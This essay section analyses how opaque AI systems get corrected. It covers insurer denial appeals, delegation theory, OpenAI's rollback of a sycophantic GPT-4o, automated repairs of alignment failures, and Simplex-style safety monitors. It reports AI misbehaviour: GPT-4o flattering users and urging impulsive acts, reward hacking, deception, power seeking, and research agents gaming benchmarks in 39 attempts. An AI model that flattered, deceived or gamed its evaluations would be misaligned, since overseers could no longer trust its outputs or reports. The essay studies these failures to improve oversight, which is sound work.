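Official figures for admissions are less extreme. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those (97% where naviHealth had issued the denial). Admission denials and ended stays are different decisions, so these figures don't refute the plaintiffs' 0.2%. They do suggest that at least 17% of the admission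 denials were wrong, if the reversals corrected real errors. The 82% that weren't appealed were never reviewed.

The reversal rate also varies widely by type of care, so it is a poor guide to how many unappealed denials would have been reversed. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals.

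Winning an appeal doesn't undo all the harm either. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that patients often wait five to six days in hospital for a decision, which raises their risk of infections and falls. The insurer may also cut off coverage again. One plaintiff, Robby Martin, says that UnitedHealth repeatedly did this to his 82-year-old father, who was recovering from a back fracture, and that his father eventually had to go home, where he died from a fall. The senators have asked the company how many patients who win an appeal then receive another notice ending their coverage, and how soon. If another notice arrives a few days later, the appeal has reversed one denial without fixing what caused it.

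If independent doctors instead rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen denials and found 50 wrong, the error rate would probably be between 4% and 6%. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files because it can't tell from the current data whether the denials were appropriate, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. A full check would also have to include approvals, since no patient appeals when an insurer wrongly agrees to pay. Appeals therefore can't test HEALTH CARE un-covered's claim that the errors overwhelmingly run towards denying care.

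The doctors doing this would need the patients' records and the coverage rules. They wouldn't need to know how nH Predict works.

### The case in court

In February 2025, federal judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealthcare's plan documents say that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise.

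In March 2026, a magistrate judge in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records of staff evaluations and pay, and of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It may withhold the source code, data and rules because the judge was not persuaded that they mattered to the contract claims. The court can therefore investigate who really made the decisions without anyone inspecting the model's internals, though this won't establish whether the decisions were medically right.

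In May the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in their position. In August the plaintiffs were opposing the company's attempt to add a new defence (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). By late October the court had not certified a class, and it has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

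### Success before and after correction

Suppose an insurer, or any other organisation, had a much better way of correcting errors than appeals. It would still have to decide how much work to hand over. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a rule for this. A principal lets an agent handle a set of tasks, and a corrector reviews the outputs and fixes the errors it catches. The raw success rate r is the share of outputs that are right before correction, and the corrected success rate s is the share that are right afterwards. If the corrector reviews everything and catches a fraction k of the errors, then

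s = r + (1 − r)k.

Suppose a corrector catches 90% of an agent's errors. If the agent gets 80% of tasks right, the delivered quality is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.9, or 98%. If the agent deteriorates and gets only 50% right, the delivered quality is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.9, or 95%. The agent's mistakes per 100 tasks rise from 20 to 50, but the people who receive the work see an increase from 2 to 5. Azevedo calls this masking and measures it by s/r, the delivered quality divided by the agent's own accuracy, which rises from about 1.2 to 1.9.

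Masking does little harm as long as the corrector keeps up. But a manager who sees delivered quality of 95% may decide that the agent needs less supervision. If the corrector then reviews only half of the outputs, delivered quality falls to 72.5%. With the original agent, the same cut would have reduced it only to 89%. Azevedo therefore argues that an agent's authority should depend on its raw rate and never on the corrected one.

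He also derives the minimum share of outputs the corrector has to review to deliver quality q, which is (q − r)/((1 − r)k). For a target of 95%, this is 83% when the agent gets 80% right, and 100% when it gets 50% right. If the agent gets less than 50% right, no amount of reviewing is enough, and the rule is not to delegate until someone improves the agent or the corrector.

The rest of the rule is less convincing. The raw success rate sets a ceiling on how much of each type of task the agent may handle, and below the ceiling the principal picks the allocation that meets the target at the lowest cost of oversight. In Azevedo's solution, the amount of delegated work is proportional to r√(r(1 − r)), which is highest at r = 0.75. The principal would then delegate about three times as much work on tasks that the agent gets right 75% of the time as on tasks that it gets right 99% of the time.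 Azevedo's reason, that reviews rarely find errors where the agent is very strong, is a good reason to review those tasks less but hardly a reason to delegate fewer of them.

The model assumes that each output is either right or wrong, so a trivial mistake counts the same as a fatal one. It also assumes that reviewers catch a constant share of errors, k, though they may well miss a larger share when they face more than twice as many. If k fell from 0.9 to 0.7 as the agent deteriorated, delivered quality would be 85%, and the decline would be easier to see. Azevedo tested the rule mainly in simulations built on its assumptions, and he says that his work is not a study of real use.

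The rule depends most on someone being able to observe r, the agent's own success rate. Azevedo grants that this is only partly possible, because the final results no longer show that rate once a corrector has changed the outputs. He suggests checking a sample before correction or running a separate evaluation alongside the normal process.

Insurers would need such a sample even though appeals correct too few denials to hide many errors. Suppose again that 5,000 of 100,000 denials are wrong and patients win 180 appeals. An insurer that treats every unappealed denial as correct would record a raw success rate of 99.82%, when the true rate is 95%. Keeping separate records of decisions before and after appeal wouldn't help, because neither set would identify most of the errors.

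### Delegating every decision, or only some

Azevedo's rule assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that may want something different from the principal. The principal has beliefs about the world and is uncertain about what the agent believes and wants. She faces decision problems, each a set of options.

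Universal delegation means that a principal is willing to hand an agent any decision problem. She is willing if, for every problem, she expects the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. Bounded delegation covers only certain problems, or those likely to arise in some context.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation is rational only under a very strict condition. Whenever the principal would strictly prefer one option to another if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must strictly prefer it too. This must hold for every pair of options and for everything the agent might believe and want.

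The proof assumes that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that an indifferent agent might choose either way. It also assumes that, for any two options and any event, there is a third option that amounts to one of them if the event happens and to the other if it doesn't. This last assumption makes the condition strict, because a single disagreement is then enough to construct a decision problem in which only that disagreement matters, and the principal would be wrong to delegate that problem.

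In an example adapted from the paper, a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and nobody knows yet what it will cost. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely, so on her own she would buy at any price below 50 cents. The agent aims to make her money and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She considers the agent far too cautious, because she is certain that it will rain if the agent's estimate is 60% and that it will stay dry if the estimate is 40%.

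She should let the agent decide. If the price is below 40 cents, the agent always buys, as she would, and above 60 cents neither would buy. In between, the agent buys only when rain is coming, which she couldn't do alone. At 50 cents, it earns her 25 cents on average, and she would earn nothing by herself.

The principal can safely delegate every ordinary bet on rain, but not every bet, because she and the agent would disagree about some. Suppose someone offers a ticket for 90 cents, with a full refund unless the agent's estimate is 60%. The principal expects to make 5 cents on average, since she gets a refund half the time and makes 10 cents the other half. The agent would refuse the ticket, because when its estimate is 60% it thinks the ticket is worth only 60 cents.

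Now suppose the agent is somewhat misaligned because it enjoys gambling, and it values each purchase at 5 cents more than the principal does. It will then buy at up to 45 cents when its estimate is 40%, and at up to 65 cents when its estimate is 60%. At every price, the principal still does at least as well as she would alone. This stops being true when the agent's bonus from gambling exceeds 10 cents. With a bonus of 20 cents, it would buy a 55-cent ticket whatever its estimate, and she would lose 5 cents on average. So within this narrow class of decisions, she can accept a definite amount of misalignment.

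Delegation can also be worthwhile because the agent has access to better opportunities, an advantage Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In one example, Alice can choose among three boxes with uncertain contents and expects to gain 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, so delegating to him raises her expected gain to 1.90. She would still expect to gain more by delegating if he charged her 1 per box.

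Another of the paper's examples is less persuasive. A risk-averse expert charges Alice $50, and the scoring method recommends that she delegate. But according to the paper's own table of outcomes, she would lose about $2 per box on average, compared with nothing if she left the boxes shut. Without the fee, she would gain about $23. Anyone using the framework should probably check its scores against the expected payoffs.

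The theorem matters for the elimination view because it applies even when the principal knows exactly what the agent believes and wants. The agent could still rank some options differently than she does, and then she shouldn't let it decide everything. Transparency is therefore not enough to justify universal delegation. Bounded delegation can be rational even while she is uncertain about the agent's beliefs and values.

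The principal can apply this rule without a record of errors, but she needs sensible probabilities, which usually come from experience. In the rain example, the result depends on her being right that an estimate of 60% means certain rain. If it rained on only half of those days, the agent would lose her money at any price between 50 and 60 cents. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by trying both delegating and deciding herself, then comparing the results, though they add that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. This method also requires her to see how each decision turned out. An insurer sees the savings from a denial immediately, but may learn that the denial was wrong only if the patient appeals.

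The rule also counts only what matters to the principal. If the insurer is the principal and cares mostly about costs, it could rationally delegate to a tool that denies too much care, since patients bear most of the harm. Appeals and lawsuits change this only if they make wrong denials expensive for the insurer.

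## Repairing a model without understanding it

A successful appeal against a denial reverses one decision. People can also correct a system by rolling it back to an earlier version, retraining it to avoid the failure, or finding and removing the cause of the failure. These corrections require different knowledge.

| Correction | What people need | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing one decision | The right answer in that case | The system makes the same error in the next case |
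| Rolling back to an earlier version | A stored version without the fault | The fault returns with a later update |
| Retraining against the failure | Examples of the failure, or a test for it | The failure continues in a form that nobody tested |
| Removing the cause | An explanation of the failure | The explanation is wrong or incomplete |

Of the four kinds of repair, only removing the cause requires an explanation. If the other three are usually enough, opacity does little to prevent correction. The elimination view is stronger if errors keep coming back until someone finds their cause. None of the four helps when people find an error too late to undo the harm.

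### An update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them rather than giving better answers. As well as flattering people, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

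According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

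Three days is a short lag, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old version could not undo anything they had done on the new version's advice.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it now says was the wrong decision.

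The A/B test was a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with and so can give a more sycophantic model better ratings. Adding more users would have made the measurement of their approval more precise, but would not have shown whether the model deserved it.

OpenAI did not need to understand the model's internals to roll it back. It needed a stored copy of the earlier version and good reason to think that version behaved better. By the time OpenAI published its longer account on 2 May, the old version was back in use, and the company still called its explanation of the fault an early assessment.

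Rolling back worked because the update had introduced the fault. If every earlier version had been just as sycophantic, restoring one would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI also had to give up whatever improvements the update contained, at least for a while.

### Looking for the cause in the training process

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to revise its training techniques. The blogger Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but compared the second account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

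The second account is about reward signals, the scores that determine which answers training makes more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

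This is plausible, but OpenAI describes no experiment that isolates the cause. The obvious experiment would be to train versions with different combinations of the changes. Three changes have 8 combinations, which might be manageable, but ten have 1,024.

The company could improve its review process without settling the question. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results are good, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, volunteers will try a model early. These measures should make it easier to catch another sycophantic model, whatever the cause.

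OpenAI later traced another fault to its source. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal used to train it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. Finding this strong clue required only counting words in the outputs.

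OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But the habit of mentioning goblins had already spread. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a workaround, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex.

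People can sometimes find and remove the cause of a behaviour without examining the network's internals, because the cause lies in the training process. Finding it reduces training opacity, at least for that behaviour, but leaves inference opacity unchanged. Removing the cause doesn't repair a model that has already learned the behaviour.

Sometimes developers can't correct a model's errors even when they have a good idea of the cause. D. S. Battistoli, a commenter on a post by Schliesser, recalls Amazon's attempt to assess job applicants with a model trained on the CVs of its own staff. The model marked down CVs that contained terms referring to women. On Battistoli's account, Amazon had a good sense of what in the data caused this, but repeated retraining didn't eliminate the bias, and the company abandoned the project.

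### Automated repairs of ten failures

The best evidence about retraining comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to repair small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The agents worked on ten failures:

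- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief;
- jailbreaks, or complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised;
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing;
- power seeking, or taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage;
- deception, or stating under pressure something the model otherwise treats as false;
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support;
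- social bias, or letting a person's demographic group affect what the model writes;
- privacy violation, or revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty, or answering confidently without knowing.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to use the test questions.

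Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score for a repair was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. For example, a repair that closes 64%, 64% and 8% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 32%, although the ordinary average is about 45%. A repair that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark has a combined score of zero.

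According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Side effects are harder to judge. The researchers tested each repaired model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a repair only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. With a few hundred questions per test, a score could fall by about 11 to 13 points without the repair being rejected. Instruction-following got worse in all ten reported repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but probably not all ten. Anthropic's description of the fixes as working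 "without degrading capabilities" therefore seems too strong. Chen and colleagues say more carefully that the repairs largely preserved capabilities.

They also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

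Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably benefited from lucky measurements. Researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas, too. Anthropic's most striking comparison, in which the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, uses the *average* human proposal. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

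Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. When a repair is this cheap to try and a test shows whether it worked, people can fix a model by trial and error with much less understanding of why it fails.

### How much the repairs used the model's internals

Most of the repairs didn't use the model's internals. The agents usually trained a model on examples of better behaviour. In most cases, some of these examples came from the model itself. But 24% of the 1,601 proposed methods used activation steering, which means finding a direction in the model's activations that is associated with a behaviour, then pushing the activations along it or away from it.

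Steering was much more common for sycophancy, where 74% of the methods used it. The winning method first steered the model away from sycophancy, then trained it to imitate the steered version of itself.

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with restrictions. Agents limited to plain training on examples closed at most 6.0% of the gap. A second group, which could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7%, and agents without these restrictions closed 26.4%. The second group therefore achieved about 70% of the unrestricted result without steering. Steering probably accounts for much of the rest, but the restrictions also ruled out other techniques, and each result comes from a single search.

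An engineer can use a model's internals in this way without coming close to understanding them. To steer a model away from sycophancy, she needs to know that a certain change to its internals makes it less sycophantic, but not how it arrives at a sycophantic answer or what else the change affects.

### The case for finding root causes

Schliesser thinks opacity makes it harder to learn from disasters. After a crash, investigators often work backwards from the damage to its cause, and aircraft carry flight recorders partly to make this possible. He argues that investigators may be able to show that a language model's output contributed to a disaster without being confident about which instructions or internal states produced it. He says language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder and wonders whether one is possible at reasonable cost.

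Part of this problem is easier for software than for aircraft, because engineers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like, then change one word at a time. SusanC, another commenter on Schliesser's post, similarly suggests investigating odd behaviour with related test questions. If a company has kept the exact input, the model version and the random choices made during the run, its engineers can in principle recompute every activation. That would give them a more complete record than any flight recorder provides, but interpreting it would be difficult.

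Schliesser's own example from aviation also gives some support to the tolerance view. He cites George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures. Smith noted that being unable to rule out a possible cause of a crash can be reason enough to guard against it. Engineers who do this make aircraft safer without knowing what caused the crash. OpenAI could similarly have guarded against every change it suspected, though it might then have lost some harmless improvements.

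In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang accepts that doctors can be justified in relying on an opaque algorithm, but he thinks hospitals must also try to prevent its mistakes from recurring. The standard way to reduce medical errors is to investigate the factors behind a failure and change them, and Lang worries that this is impossible with a black box. If an algorithm is 97% accurate, we might have to accept that the other 3% of patients will keep suffering. Retraining may help only after many more mistakes, and it may never fully correct the flaw. Lang adds that victims deserve some assurance that others will not needlessly suffer the same harm.

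Hospitals can sometimes prevent a model's errors from recurring without understanding how the model works. Suppose it makes 300 errors in 10,000 patients, and 200 of those errors concern the 500 patients with asthma. A hospital that notices this can have doctors assess those 500 patients without the model. The model would then make 100 errors in the remaining 9,500 patients, a rate of about 1.1%. But this works only if the errors have something in common that shows up in the records. If they don't, Lang's objection is much stronger, because the hospital has no obvious way to tell which patients are at risk.

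A failure also has causes outside the model. OpenAI could find out why it had released a sycophantic model by looking at its own tests and decisions, and it could change both. Lang wants this kind of investigation, though it helps a developer catch the next bad model rather than avoid training one.

### Telling a cure from a suppressed symptom

A repair may stop a failure only in the situations that people test. Chen and colleagues let agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means it made the model slightly worse.

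The same pattern appeared with jailbreaks. Three teams of agents each improved results on a different benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. Some of the rejected methods had simply taught the model to refuse more. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The main repairs also improved behaviour on unseen benchmarks, which is a harder test. The researchers then used Petri, a tool for testing models in invented scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to provoke the failure over several turns and scored the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For prompt injection, the best method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest possible score. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the best method had closed 82% of the gap on the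 benchmarks. Petri is deliberately adversarial, so the 28% and 82% aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the deceptive behaviour remained after the repair.

Even a good result on an unseen benchmark applies to only one kind of failure, because the researchers chose each unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the ones the agents had worked on. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, so a repair for one may not work for the other.

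A repair that removed the cause should also last. If further training on unrelated tasks brings the failure back, the repair probably only suppressed it. Some methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge seem to have hidden it in a similar way. Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

The most direct evidence about a cause comes from changing it and seeing whether the failure changes too. One of the human proposals that Chen and colleagues reprint cites such an experiment. Researchers transplanted a model's activations from a neutral version of a question into its processing of a version that pressured it, and its resistance to the pressure rose from 49% to 86%. This suggests that the model had the right answer available but the pressure interfered with its use. The experiment provided useful evidence about the cause even though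 the researchers could not follow every step of the computation.

The corresponding experiment for GPT-4o would be to retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the sycophancy disappears. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so it couldn't show which ones caused the sycophancy.

A repair that only seems to work can be more dangerous than one that obviously fails. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowingly failing to make a model safe from failing while confident of success. In the second case, the repair may lead people to delegate more to the model. They think automated research is especially prone to such false confidence where its results are hard to check. Chen and colleagues reduce the risk by using benchmarks instead of human judgement, but agents can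 try to exploit benchmarks too. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, including 10 in which the agent had created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. None of the cheating attempts became a reported repair.

How much evidence a repair needs depends on how rare and how harmful the failure is. The study's benchmarks average about 200 questions each. If a repaired model passed all 200, we could be 95% confident only that it fails at most 1.5% of the time. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation in which the failure could occur, there could be up to 7.5 million failures a week. That might be tolerable for mild flattery, which OpenAI would probably notice within days, as it did in 2025.

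Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't repair a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help either if nobody has seen the failure or if earlier versions share it. Finding causes is most valuable when such failures are also very harmful, because engineers who knew the cause could remove it without waiting for enough disasters to train against.

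## An unverified flight controller behind a verified switch

Engineers can sometimes protect people from a fault without finding its cause or waiting for it to appear. In aviation, they do this by letting an opaque, unproven controller fly an aircraft only while a simpler, proven controller could still rescue it. This gives them a structural guarantee, which comes from how the parts fit together and doesn't require anyone to know what the opaque controller will do.

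### Simple parts around a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha published the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Crenshaw, 2008). Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with the example of sorting a list. One program sorts quickly, but nobody can prove that it always works. Another, called bubble sort, is slow but provably correct. A small verified program allows the fast one only to reorder the items, then checks the order in one pass. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

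Although it is easy to check that a list is in order, it is often impossible to check that a steering command is correct. Sha's design instead checks whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command. If it couldn't, the switch rejects the command and the backup takes over. Otherwise the switch allows the command, even though it may be wrong. This design, called the Simplex architecture, consists of a complex controller, a simple backup, and a monitor that decides when to switch between them.

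Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the 747's control laws can handle.

Simplex is one of a family of methods called run-time assurance, which check safety during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a human. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed no information about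 why the pilot wasn't pulling up.

### The argument for safety and its premises

An aircraft can be doomed before it has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs a *safe set*, a set of states (positions, speeds and headings) with two properties:

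1. No state in the set breaks a safety rule.
2. If the backup takes over in any of these states, the aircraft stays in the set.

Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to. The command goes through if that state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup takes over and, by the second property, keeps the aircraft in the set. So an aircraft that starts in the safe set never leaves it, and by the first property it never breaks a safety rule. This argument assumes nothing about the complex controller, so it holds whether that controller is a neural network or a random number generator.

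It does assume that engineers know the safe set, that the sensors are right, that the switch is fast enough and that the backup works. We can see how much depends on these premises by working out when a drone has to turn away from a boundary. Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 m/s. It takes 0.8 seconds in total for the monitor to notice, switch, and roll the drone into a 30-degree banked turn. During the delay, the drone covers 16 m. It then needs one turn radius of further room before it is flying parallel to the boundary. For speed v, delay t, bank angle φ and gravitational acceleration g = 9.81 m/s², the distance needed is

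D = v·t + v²/(g·tan φ) = 16 m + 71 m = 87 m.

If the monitor switches 87 m before the boundary, the drone barely avoids crossing it. The drone then has to keep circling, because it can't stop in the air. At twice the speed, the turn radius would be four times as large, and the monitor would have to switch about 314 m before the boundary.

The table shows what happens if the monitor still switches at 87 m but one premise is false.

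| False premise | What actually happens | Distance needed | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors are right | The drone is 10 m nearer the boundary than its sensors indicate | 97 m | 10 m |
| The switch is fast enough | The delay is 1.8 seconds | 107 m | 20 m |
| Engineers know the safe set | A 5 m/s wind that they left out blows towards the boundary | 121 m | 34 m |
| The backup works | The drone only banks to 20 degrees | 128 m | 41 m |

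Engineers can allow for such errors by switching earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of shrinking the safe set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a timestep lasts. But margins reduce what the drone can do. Allowing for all four errors at once would take about 215 m. If the monitor applied that distance regardless of heading, a drone over a field 500 m wide could use only a strip about 70 m wide in the middle.

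A monitor that predicts the recovery path during flight can use smaller margins, but it needs more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this trade-off as the main constraint on safe switching.

Switching too early can also make people less safe. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers had earlier asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they judged an intervention acceptable if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

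The monitor, the switch and the backup also have to run correctly. The guarantee in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) holds only if the safety controller and decision module execute correctly. Sha says that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", and note that a second monitor would need a third, and so on. Defenders of Simplex respond by keeping the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify.

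The guarantee therefore requires a lot of transparency about the aircraft, its surroundings and the safety mechanism, but the controller can stay opaque. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety doesn't get harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and that the verification doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes. This is a big advantage over systems like the mammography software, where an update changed which women got a second reader.

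Even the backup can be opaque if the monitor checks its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. If the backup's new plan fails the check, the aircraft can follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks used this way provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

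### Proving things about the network itself

The alternative is to verify the neural network directly. The best-known attempt involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 MB in total. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right.

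Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests can't prove a network never gives bad advice, because its inputs vary continuously and there are always untested cases between the tested ones. They built a tool, also called Reluplex, that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If the tool proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input it covers.

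The difficulty comes from the neurons, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If we knew which of these two states each neuron was in, the network would be a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these neurons, so there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts with values that may break some of the neurons' rules, repairs them step by step, and considers a neuron's two states separately only when repairs keep failing. Doing this for about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

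The table gives some of the results. Times are totals across the networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never "clear of conflict" in certain cases where the intruder is directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
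| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Found a counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Unlike a Simplex guarantee, a proof about a network doesn't apply to the retrained version, so someone would have to verify the network again.

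These proofs also have limits. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee correct results. It can also be difficult to choose which property to prove. One property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the *worst* option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but people later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. Even a perfect proof covers only the advice. Avoiding a collision also depends on the aircraft's sensors and on how it and the intruder move, so we still need assumptions about the world even when we verify the networks directly.

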